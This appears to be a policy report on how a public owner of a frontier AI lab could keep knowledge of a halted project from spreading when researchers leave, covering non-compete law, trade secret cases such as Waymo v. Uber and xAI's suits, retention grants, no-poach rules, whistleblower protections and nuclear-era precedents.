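Suppose a training method is worth $100 million to a rival on the day the researcher resigns, and loses half its value every three months or a little longer. It would be worth about $28 million after six months and about $8 million after twelve. Britain's old plan to limit non-compete clauses to three months would have left the rival with a method worth about $53 million.

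Google appears to think that delaying competitors by six months is worthwhile. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months so that competitors would benefit less from them. The shorter of DeepMind's reported restrictions on departing staff also lasts six months.

But the cost of a benchmark score is only loosely related to the value of a secret. That cost falls partly because chips get cheaper, companies cut their prices, and small models are trained to imitate large ones, and none of this makes a particular training method less useful. A secret's value also doesn't fade smoothly, since a method may keep its full value until a rival discovers it or someone publishes it, and then lose nearly all of it in a day. Some ideas stay valuable for many years. If Google had kept the transformer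 secret in 2017, the secret would have been worth far more by 2026.

Other knowledge loses value more slowly. A researcher who is good at judging which experiments are worth running will still be good at it after a year, although she will have missed a year of practice and of her old lab's unpublished results. Her contacts last even longer, since most of the colleagues who trust her will still work in the field. The next table compares the 13-fold rate with two invented rates, one for a method that loses value more slowly and one for judgment and contacts.

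| Delay | Value falls 13-fold a year | Value falls 3-fold a year | Value falls 1.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 53% left | 76% left | 96% left |
| 6 months | 28% left | 58% left | 91% left |
| 12 months | 8% left | 33% left | 83% left |
| 24 months | 0.6% left | 11% left | 69% left |

Delay may reduce the value of a researcher's knowledge least when her project has been halted. Secrets lose value mainly because other people catch up. If a public owner halted research that no other lab had started, the project leader's knowledge could be almost as valuable after a year of garden leave as on the day she resigned.

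Delaying a researcher's move would still be useful. Suppose the halt lasts two years and the project leader resigns four months into it. If she can start at a rival immediately, the rival has 20 months to work on the project before the halt ends. Six months of leave reduces that to 14 months, and twelve months reduces it to eight. If the halt is permanent, a year of leave only postpones the leak, though the government could use that year to bring the rival under the same rule.

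### Could a public owner do more?

A public owner could write non-compete clauses into the employment contracts of the labs it controls, but this would achieve little in California, because Section 16600 applies to a company's contracts whoever owns its shares. A federal fund might argue that state law can't interfere with its work. Nobody appears to have tested that argument for a company that the government only partly owns, and it seems weak while Congress has passed no law on the matter.

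One of California's exceptions could help restrict founders. Under the California Business and Professions Code (2005), someone who sells a business, including an owner who sells her entire stake in it, can agree not to compete in the areas where the company operates. A public fund that bought out a founder completely could therefore ask her to agree to this.

The exception wouldn't cover most of the staff. It wouldn't apply to a researcher who kept some of her shares. If the fund bought every employee's few shares just to bind them to non-competes, a court would probably reject the arrangement, as California courts have rejected other sales designed to get around the ban. The exception wouldn't apply under the Sanders bill, because the labs would issue new shares to the fund and no founder would sell anything.

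A lab could instead move its most sensitive projects to a state more willing to enforce non-competes, such as Florida, and require everyone on them to live there and accept two years of garden leave. If a researcher then left for San Francisco, a Florida court would probably order her to wait, but a California court might refuse to enforce that order. No AI case has tested this. The requirement would also drive away some of the people the projects needed, so a halt would stop work that was already short of staff.

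Congress could probably require a waiting period for frontier researchers even in California, because federal law overrides conflicting state law and Congress has broad power over business that crosses state lines. No such law exists, and the last federal effort, in 2024, was to ban non-compete clauses nationwide. Researchers would surely challenge a waiting period in court, perhaps arguing that it restricted their speech as well as where they could work. It would also be hard to enforce against someone who had already moved abroad.

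The closest models in federal law are rules for former officials. After a senior bank examiner took a job at Riggs Bank, which he had supervised, Congress barred such examiners from working for a bank they had recently overseen. The ban lasts a year, and breaking it can cost up to $250,000. A similar one-year ban stops officials who handled certain contracts worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the contractor.

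These rules are weak precedents for binding AI researchers. They apply to people who chose to work for the government, and most of them aim to stop officials from doing favors for a future employer. Even if a public fund owned half of OpenAI, its researchers would not become federal officials, so Congress would have to extend the rules to them. The rules also bar people from very few employers. A bank examiner can still work for almost any bank in the country, whereas a ban on joining rival labs could cover nearly every employer that wants a frontier researcher's main skill.

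Another, narrower rule bars former federal employees from ever representing someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or lawsuit, that they personally handled in office. They can still take a job with the company involved. Congress could copy this by letting a researcher join any lab but barring her from the halted project for, say, two years. That would restrict her much less than a year at home, so she would have less reason to fight it or move abroad. But it would be difficult to enforce, because her new colleagues would be the people most likely to notice a breach, and they would benefit from it.

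## What else can hold knowledge back when a researcher leaves?

A lab can probably use trade secret law to stop a departing researcher who copied files, but probably not one who only remembers things. Paying people to stay has a mixed record, and labs can't lawfully agree not to hire each other's staff. The confidentiality terms that protect a lab's secrets can also keep its staff from warning anyone about danger.

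### What the law protects

The U.S. Code (2021) sets two main tests for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because competitors don't know it and couldn't easily find it out by proper means. A lab's settings for a large training run would probably pass both tests, but a method the lab had described in a paper would fail, even if the lab guarded its internal notes well.

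The value can be potential. A method that a public owner has forbidden a lab to use could therefore still qualify, because a rival would pay for it even though the lab earns nothing from it.

Taking a secret means acquiring it by improper means, or disclosing or using it without the owner's consent. PolicyRisk's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists theft, bribery, lying, spying and breaking a duty of secrecy as improper. A researcher can properly learn a method at work, but she breaks her duty if she explains it to her next employer. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so the lab has no claim against a rival's staff who work out the same method themselves.

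A researcher can take her general skill to a new employer. Courts won't let her old employer claim what any capable person would learn by working in the field, because she can't unlearn it and could otherwise never work for anyone else. General skill includes knowing how to spot a training run that is going wrong, but the exact settings that rescued one run at her old lab are probably a trade secret. Much of what a senior researcher knows falls somewhere between the two, and her new employer will prefer to call it general skill.

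A trade secret is still a trade secret if a departing researcher has it only in her memory. Ohio's supreme court held in 2008 that a client list could be a trade secret even though the departing employee had memorized it. Knowledge of failed experiments can also qualify as a trade secret.

Sandeen's *The "New" Economic Espionage Act* reproduces the federal trade secrets statute as amended by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A court can order a rival to stop using a secret and award damages, which it can triple if the taking was willful and malicious. Stealing a secret can also be a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The statute also applies to American citizens and permanent residents who break it abroad.

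None of this depends on whether the secret is dangerous. In exceptional circumstances, a court can let the rival keep using the secret in return for a royalty, which would compensate the lab without stopping the leak. The lab can also settle or decide not to sue. But the Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, so a government worried about a dangerous method might not have to wait for the lab to act.

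### When a court can keep someone out of a job

In some states, an employer can ask a court to temporarily bar a former employee from taking a job at a rival, even before she has disclosed anything, if the new job is so similar to her old one that she is bound to use her former employer's secrets. The National Law Review's *First Federal Civil Trade Secrets Law Is Now Effective* explains this doctrine, called inevitable disclosure. In the best-known case, a federal court in Illinois kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker Oats for about five months from December 1994.

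The Defend Trade Secrets Act limits such orders. A court can't use it to stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". A court could order a researcher to stay off similar work if her messages showed that she planned to hand over a project's results, but not just because she had led the project. An order also can't conflict with a state law against restraints on people's work, such as California's.

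California courts reject inevitable disclosure completely. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the court refused to let a lock maker use the doctrine against a sales executive who had gone to a competitor. The court reasoned that the doctrine would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-compete clauses, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Another California court held in 2010 that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation.

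The project leader in this report's opening example could therefore take a similar job at a California rival, even if everyone involved expected her to draw on the halted project. Her old lab would have to wait for evidence that she had disclosed or used a secret, or was about to.

### Waymo against Uber

The largest case of this kind so far arose after Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, left in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought that August. Google's project later became a separate company, Waymo, which sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before he left.

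In May 2017 the judge barred Levandowski from Uber's work on lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings, and Uber fired him. Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, during the first week of the trial. Uber gave Waymo about $245 million of its own stock and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

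Uber kept working on self-driving cars until it sold the project in 2020, though it lost a leading engineer and a lot of money because of the lawsuit. That was a reasonable result for Waymo, which wanted to protect its investment. But a public owner that had halted research because it was dangerous would have little use for shares in the company that had restarted it.

### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI's first lawsuit was against Xuechen Li, a researcher who helped to develop Grok and had access to all of the company's technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on 25 July 2025, renamed and compressed them, and deleted his browser history. Three days later he resigned, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says the stolen secrets could save a competitor billions of dollars in research, though it had an obvious reason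 to choose a large figure.

PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reports that routine security reviews revealed the copying after Li left. xAI says he then admitted it in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing.

In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its information. OpenAI withdrew its offer. The order is in tension with the federal rule against keeping people out of jobs, but it was temporary, and xAI had evidence of copied files. Li's lawyer also conceded that the court would issue some kind of order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The suit against him was still pending in June 2026.

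xAI's other suit, against OpenAI itself, failed. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, two of whom had allegedly taken confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. xAI tried again, relying on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed the new version on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend it.

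Lin considered it routine to ask job candidates about their past work. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. A rival can therefore ask a candidate what she has worked on, and learn a good deal from her answers, without much legal risk, as long as it doesn't ask her for secrets or use ones it knows she shouldn't have shared.

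The success of the first suit also weakened the second. The order kept Li from ever starting at OpenAI, so xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used what he took. This is a drawback for a lab that wants compensation, but a public owner that only wanted to contain a method would be satisfied with the first result.

### Apple against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, in a case about consumer devices, not AI models. The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026) reports Apple's claim that one former employee kept a company laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of confidential hardware files. Apple later said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

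OpenAI denies the allegations and says that Apple is trying to stop its employees from leaving. On 14 October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar the former employees from using Apple's information at OpenAI. He was less willing to let Apple search every device that might hold its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the company wanted to inspect the devices of only a few of the 400 former Apple employees. The same day, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence, as Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

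OpenAI, in turn, claims that someone who moved from Apple to OpenAI and back sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Apple says it found no evidence of this.

Apple and OpenAI won't go to trial until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). That is a year after Apple sued. Many AI training methods could lose most of their value in that time, so an early court order matters much more in AI than the final judgment.

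### Files leave evidence and memories don't

Most of the evidence in these cases came from computers. Investigators can check logs to see who downloaded what and when, and they can search a laptop or a personal account. An employer can also demand that the files be deleted and then check that they were. But a researcher who explains a method to new colleagues at a whiteboard may leave no record to search or delete.

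A lab can sometimes prove indirectly that a rival used its secrets. In 2019, the self-driving company WeRide won an early court order against AllRide, a rival that WeRide's former chief executive had allegedly founded with WeRide's code. AllRide had shown advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide.

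Similar evidence is much harder to find in a language model. A model's developers often can't explain which parts of its training produced a particular ability, so an outsider is unlikely to trace it to one remembered method. AI companies also release more capable models often, which makes a sudden improvement look less suspicious. AI agents will probably weaken WeRide's argument about speed further, because three people who use thousands of agents to rebuild a program in a few weeks can say that the agents did it.

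In a large leak, a lab may have strong evidence against the people who took the least valuable information. A careless engineer who downloads old design files creates a record that the lab can find, but no such record exists when a project leader takes only ten years of experience.

### Paying people to stay

A lab can also make leaving expensive. Besides the usual shares that vest over several years, it can match a rival's offer or award a retention grant, which is paid only if the researcher stays. For example, a lab that halts a project might give its leader $12 million in shares to stay for two years. How well a grant works depends partly on when it pays out.

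| Months after the grant | Lost by leaving if it vests monthly | Lost by leaving if it all vests at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12 million | $12 million |
| 6 | $9 million | $12 million |
| 12 | $6 million | $12 million |
| 18 | $3 million | $12 million |
| 24 | Nothing | Nothing |

If a researcher's two-year grant vests monthly, she loses less by leaving as time passes, and a rival that waits a year can replace what she would lose for half the price. If the grant is paid all at once at the end, she stands to lose the full amount until the last day, but everyone with the same grant is then free to leave on the same day. Under either schedule, the halt may last longer than the grant.

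Labs have spent heavily to keep researchers from leaving. In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 research and engineering employees special awards paid over two years, worth several million dollars each for the top researchers. That October, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares to investors. A share sale gives employees less reason to leave for a company whose shares they can sell, but it also gives them enough money to leave whenever they like.

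xAI discovered this with Li. In June 2025 it arranged for him to sell shares for more than $4.7 million. In July he asked to sell more, and xAI arranged another $2.2 million, partly because it wanted to keep him. He received that money on the day he allegedly copied the files. Google had a similar experience with its car project. It paid Levandowski about $120 million in bonuses, and Bloomberg reported in 2017 that the bonuses had made some of the project's early staff rich enough to quit.

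These failures became public because they ended in lawsuits or news stories. When a grant works, the researcher stays, which rarely makes the news. No public study compares AI researchers who received retention grants with similar colleagues who didn't, so the grants may work better than the famous cases suggest. Axios is skeptical, noting that frequent moves leave companies paying repeatedly for the same small group of people.

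Competition for recruits also weakens these tools. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares to vest, which makes the company more attractive to join but easier to leave. Since January 2026, California has restricted contracts that make employees repay money when they quit, so a lab there is safer paying a retention bonus late than paying it early and trying to get it back.

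A retention grant doesn't remove a researcher's non-financial reasons for leaving. If she wants to finish the halted project, $12 million may persuade her to wait, but a rival can offer her both the money and the project.

### Why labs can't agree to stop hiring each other's staff

US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree not to compete for workers. This makes a no-poach pact between labs illegal, though it would be the simplest way to stop researchers from moving between them.

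Several of Silicon Valley's largest companies agreed in the 2000s not to recruit each other's employees. In 2007 Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, complained to Google's chief executive about a recruiter who had approached an Apple engineer, and Google decided to fire the recruiter. The Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar in September 2010, and they agreed to stop. About 64,000 employees then sued these companies and Lucasfilm, and won settlements totaling $435 million, or about $6,800 each before legal fees.

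Since 2016 the Justice Department has treated some agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff as crimes, although it lost several trials in 2022 and 2023. There are narrow exceptions. For example, two labs running a real joint project could probably agree not to hire each other's project staff until it ended, if the project needed that protection.

Labs might argue that their pact was for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering might produce unsafe buildings. The court rejected it, holding that a group of competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Congress could still exempt frontier labs from this rule.

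European law is similar. Slaughter and May's *Labour markets in the spotlight* (2026) reports that the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in June 2025, partly for agreeing not to poach each other's employees. The EU's highest court has since confirmed that such agreements are generally unlawful even without proof of harm. It left a little room for exceptions in a case about Portuguese football clubs during the COVID pandemic, so a European court might be slightly more open to a safety argument from labs.

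Slaughter and May point out that if Britain bans non-compete clauses, companies may find it somewhat easier to justify no-poach pacts. Regulators usually reject these pacts partly because an employer can protect itself with a non-compete clause instead, which restricts workers less.

A lab can still decide on its own not to hire someone, as OpenAI did when it withdrew Li's offer. A cautious lab could also refuse to let new recruits work on anything their previous employer had halted for safety reasons, though it couldn't make a deal with its rivals to do the same. Such a policy would be an easy way to slow a leak, but the labs most willing to adopt it are probably the ones where the leak would do the least harm.

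### When the old employer sells its consent

In an acqui-hire, a company hires a whole team with the old employer's permission. Using a trade secret is unlawful only without the owner's consent, so the new employer pays for a licence that lets the team continue the work they began at the old company. The old company usually survives, often with a much smaller staff.

When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's team in March 2024, it reportedly paid about $620 million to license Inflection's models and another $30 million for Inflection to waive any legal claims over the hiring. Five months later, Google licensed Character.ai's technology in the deal that brought back Noam Shazeer. In 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Axios reports that Nvidia has since done a similar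 deal for the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, one of Shazeer's co-authors on the transformer paper.

The constrained lab has to agree before anyone can license a halted project, so a public owner with enough votes could refuse. That owner would have less control over former staff. If they founded a spinout, they could sell a larger lab a licence to everything they had developed since leaving. They couldn't license secrets that still belonged to the constrained lab, but the buyer or a court might have trouble telling those secrets from the newer work.

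A licence also doesn't apply to people at their next job. When Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in 2026, he had no right to take Google's secrets with him, but he still brought his knowledge of how to build language models.

Regulators are beginning to treat these deals as takeovers. In September 2024, the CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger it could review, but allowed the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition. A government that wanted to review such deals for safety would need a new law, but it could use the CMA's reasoning that a team and its know-how can amount to a business.

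### When secrecy hides a danger

Employment contracts usually protect far more than trade secrets. xAI's agreement covers any non-public information that a competitor could use against the company. It still applies after the job ends, and it requires people to return or delete any such information they have. But in 2020 a California court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a man from working in his field.

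Confidentiality agreements can also cover safety warnings. If testers find that a model can help them design a dangerous virus, that finding is non-public and competitors would want to know it. An employee who told the public could be sued for breaking her contract, even if no competitor benefited.

A non-disparagement term goes further, since it forbids even criticism based entirely on public information. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

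OpenAI reversed its position within a week. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. The company told former employees that it would not take their vested shares and released most of them from the promise. That July, Anthropic said some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

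The change seems to have mattered. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon publicly accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly while he still owned shares in it. Under the old terms, he might have had to choose between keeping his shares and criticizing the company.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, as Sandeen reproduces it, people aren't liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and they can't collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee whose agreement omits it.

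This protection doesn't cover telling a journalist or a worried colleague at another lab. It also may not cover reporting a danger when no law has been broken, which is a serious gap because few laws govern what a lab may build.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It forbids frontier developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This applies even if the company has broken no law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

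The California protection, though, covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify. It also applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Inkling's initial training took roughly a ninth of that. A safety researcher who moves from a large lab to a spinout training models on that scale may therefore lose this protection on her first day, when she also has fewer colleagues to back her up.

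## What could a public owner do about researcher moves, and at what cost?

Since the 1940s, governments have tried to control where experts take dangerous knowledge, mostly about nuclear weapons. They have imposed lifelong secrecy duties and paid scientists to stay at home. Both measures probably helped, but neither could reliably stop a determined person with a willing buyer. A public owner of an AI lab would face many more buyers. It would probably do best with measures that leave researchers free to move but make it harder to restart halted work elsewhere.

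### Secrecy that outlasts the job

The Manhattan Project was the first American secrecy program to cover many employees of private companies and universities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. Congress made this kind of control permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data that covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. Such information is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

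The duty continues after people leave. Section 2277 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42* applies to anyone "being or having been" an employee of the government, its contractors or its licensees. It also applies to people who conspire to receive the data, so a new employer can break the law too. But the section's maximum fine is $12,500. Under the U.S. Code's *42 USC 2274*, only someone who means to injure the United States or help a foreign nation risks life in prison. If Congress copied these penalties for AI, a researcher who took a halted method to an American rival for $20 million a year would risk a fine of less than a day's pay.

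Secrecy can also drive experts away. Gernot Zippe helped develop the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs, while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. The Wilson Center's *The History of the Gas Centrifuge and Its Role in Nuclear Proliferation* describes how the US government hired him in 1958 to repeat that work in Virginia. In 1960 he had to choose between continuing in secret and leaving the country. He didn't want to do secret weapons-related research, so he went to work in Germany for a predecessor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands.

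### How A. Q. Khan took the centrifuge to Pakistan

Urenco's designs later reached Pakistan through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) dates Khan's arrival at FDO, a Dutch subcontractor, to May 1972. Within a week he had visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, with his employer's consent but without official clearance. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. A few months later he spent 16 days translating German centrifuge designs without supervision.

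*The Khan Affair* (2021), which summarizes a British government file, adds that Khan took documents home to translate and asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. Security vetting was also the wrong tool, because it was meant to protect government secrets, not to stop the spread of nuclear technology.

By October 1975 the Dutch authorities were worried, and Khan was moved off enrichment work. That December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned two years later because he had not received a proper summons. He went on to supply centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea.

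Khan kept his knowledge when he was moved to other work, and he left within about two months. A public owner that halts a project puts a whole team in the same position. Khan also kept asking former colleagues for information after he left, so monitoring the people who stay may matter too.

But he still needed special steel tubes and electrical equipment, which Pakistan had to buy abroad. David Albright, who studied Iraq's centrifuge program, considers access to such materials as important as expertise. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI.

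### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, state funding for Russian science fell by 75% in three years. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills, so they funded civilian research for them, partly through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested whether this worked. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. According to Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, 21% would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The share was 12% among people with Western grants and 25% among those without. (With half the sample in each group, those two figures average 18.5%, so the 21% may come from a slightly different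 question.)

If the grants caused the whole difference, it took about eight grants to change one scientist's mind. The grants may have caused much less of it, because scientists who win grants probably have better prospects at home anyway. The survey also measured what people would consider, not what they did. It left out the institutes of Russia's nuclear ministry, which refused access, and the grant program it was evaluating paid for it.

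Better evidence comes from a different set of grants. In 1993 the financier George Soros began giving $500, about a year's salary, to former Soviet scientists who had published at least three papers since 1988. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists just above and just below that cutoff. The grants more than doubled recipients' publications and made them more likely to stay in science.

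The effect on emigration was less encouraging. An earlier version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011), found that the $500 grants seemed to reduce emigration only in Moscow. Extra grants of $1,000 for the research teams of top scientists seemed to increase it, probably because scientists who kept publishing stayed attractive to foreign employers. These were basic researchers, not weapons experts, but a lab that keeps its best people productive may have the same problem.

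Nobody knows how many weapons scientists sold their knowledge. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 people from the Soviet biological weapons program had emigrated, with no count of how many went to countries of concern. Some knowledge also leaked without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a training program for Iranian students in St. Petersburg, which Russia closed in 1998 on national security grounds.

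### What is different about AI

An AI researcher can choose among dozens of private employers, and joining one is legal and often admired, whereas a Soviet bomb designer had few possible employers, most of them governments that his own country could tell him to avoid. The grants also worked in a country where $500 was a year's pay. Soros's program reached about 28,000 scientists, which at $500 each comes to $14 million. OpenAI gave about that much in stock to nine average employees in 2025.

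AI knowledge is also much more public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked in March 2023 and led to a family of models built on it. A duty of secrecy can't do much to contain methods that are already public.

AI researchers may also be less willing to accept controls than the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey, most of whom approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad. AI researchers agree much less about which research is dangerous, so many would see a similar control as an attack on ordinary science.

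The number of people involved is manageable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development. Only a small fraction of them would know much about any one halted project.

### Paying people to wait

A public fund could offer garden leave to everyone on a project it halts. In California the offer would probably have to be voluntary. A researcher who took another job would lose only her remaining leave pay. The offer would delay moves to rivals, spinouts and other countries, but only for people who accepted.

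Paying researchers during leave would be cheap for a fund of this size. Six months of leave for 100 researchers earning $4 million a year each would cost $200 million, less than half a percent of the $42.6 billion that a 5% stake in OpenAI was worth in July.

How long this would delay a rival is less clear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled two other kinds of delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a six-week delay to one pretraining run, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the lab did so throughout. Neither estimate is about people, but they suggest that delaying one part of the work can achieve very little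 while the rest continues, so six months without one researcher would probably delay a large rival by much less than six months.

The main problem with voluntary leave is that the people who matter most are the least likely to take it, since a project leader desperate to restart her work will refuse and someone who wanted a long holiday will accept. Compulsory leave avoids this but causes resentment. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes critics' worries that DeepMind's restrictions push researchers abroad.

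### Making it attractive to stay

A fund could instead try to replace what the halt took away by giving the project leader a budget of chips, a free choice among permitted topics, and shares that vest when the halt ends. This could reduce every kind of departure without restricting anyone. It might work especially well against spinouts, since the founders of many laser and disk-drive companies left because their employers had turned down their ideas.

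If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, reserving 1% of it for people from halted projects would cost $100 million a year, on top of any retention pay. No study has tested such an offer at an AI lab, and the Soviet evidence comes from people with far fewer alternatives.

The offer could also backfire. If stopping a project brings its staff chips and money, researchers have a reason to propose projects that someone will want to stop. A leader who can choose any topic may pick one very close to the forbidden work. And a public fund would have to convince taxpayers that multimillion-dollar awards are justified. Congress had little patience for such awards at the companies it bailed out in 2009.

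### Secrecy duties on named knowledge

Congress could create a legal category like Restricted Data for a few AI methods. People who learned one at work could take any job but couldn't pass the method on to anyone without authorization. Unlike a contract with one lab, the law could also bind the new employer.

US export controls already restrict how people share knowledge of some other technologies. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. If the government applied this rule to AI training methods, labs might have to divide their teams by nationality, which would seriously harm a field that depends on immigrants.

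*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets. But it treats the legal precedents, the costs, and what to do once a secret is out as open questions.

One difficulty is that a law has to describe what it forbids. If the government announces that nobody may share a certain way of getting models to improve their own training, it tells every rival that the method probably works. A secret list avoids this, but a researcher at another lab could discover the method herself and not know it was illegal to discuss.

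American courts are also wary of stopping people from publishing. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, though the writer had no access to secret documents. It dropped the case six months later, after other people published similar information. A vague rule would do even more damage, because researchers who couldn't tell a banned method from their general skill might be afraid to change jobs.

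### Licenses that follow the researcher

A government could require a personal license for senior work on frontier models, as many countries do for doctors and pilots. One condition might be a two-year bar on resuming a halted project, which Congress could model on its rules for former officials. This would stop researchers from continuing that project at domestic rivals or spinouts, but it would have little effect on someone who moved abroad.

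Professional codes are a weaker option, because people can ignore them without losing their jobs. In 2016 the IEEE, a large engineering association, released a report on ethical design. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) welcomes such efforts but argues that they must spread well beyond the AI community to be effective.

Enforcement would depend on what happens inside the new employer. Scher suggests checks that could be adapted for this, including interviews with researchers and regular signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way. He guesses that making some AI research a crime worldwide would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A license condition that bound only one lab's former staff would achieve far less, since everyone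 else could carry on.

Licenses also make less sense as AI takes over the research. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that it is unclear what a professional credential certifies when the licensed person didn't produce the work. It suggests holding people strictly liable for AI-produced work they sign. For a frontier lab, this could mean a named person has to approve each large training run and be liable for it.

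The most serious danger of licensing researchers is that whoever grants the licenses can end a researcher's career by refusing one. A researcher who publicly accused a government-owned lab of carelessness would need the same government's permission to keep working in her field.

### Covering new labs from the first day

The Sanders bill misses new spinouts because it applies only once a company has $200 million in yearly receipts. A law could apply earlier, for example to any company whose founders had worked on a halted project in the past two years, or to any company that planned a training run above a certain size. These companies would have to follow the safety rule from the start, even if the public fund took no shares until much later.

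A founder test would be easy to avoid, because the project leader could call herself an adviser and let a friend register the company. It would also make investors wary of backing particular people. Anthropic's founders might have found it harder to raise their first $124 million if a rule written for their old employer had still applied to them.

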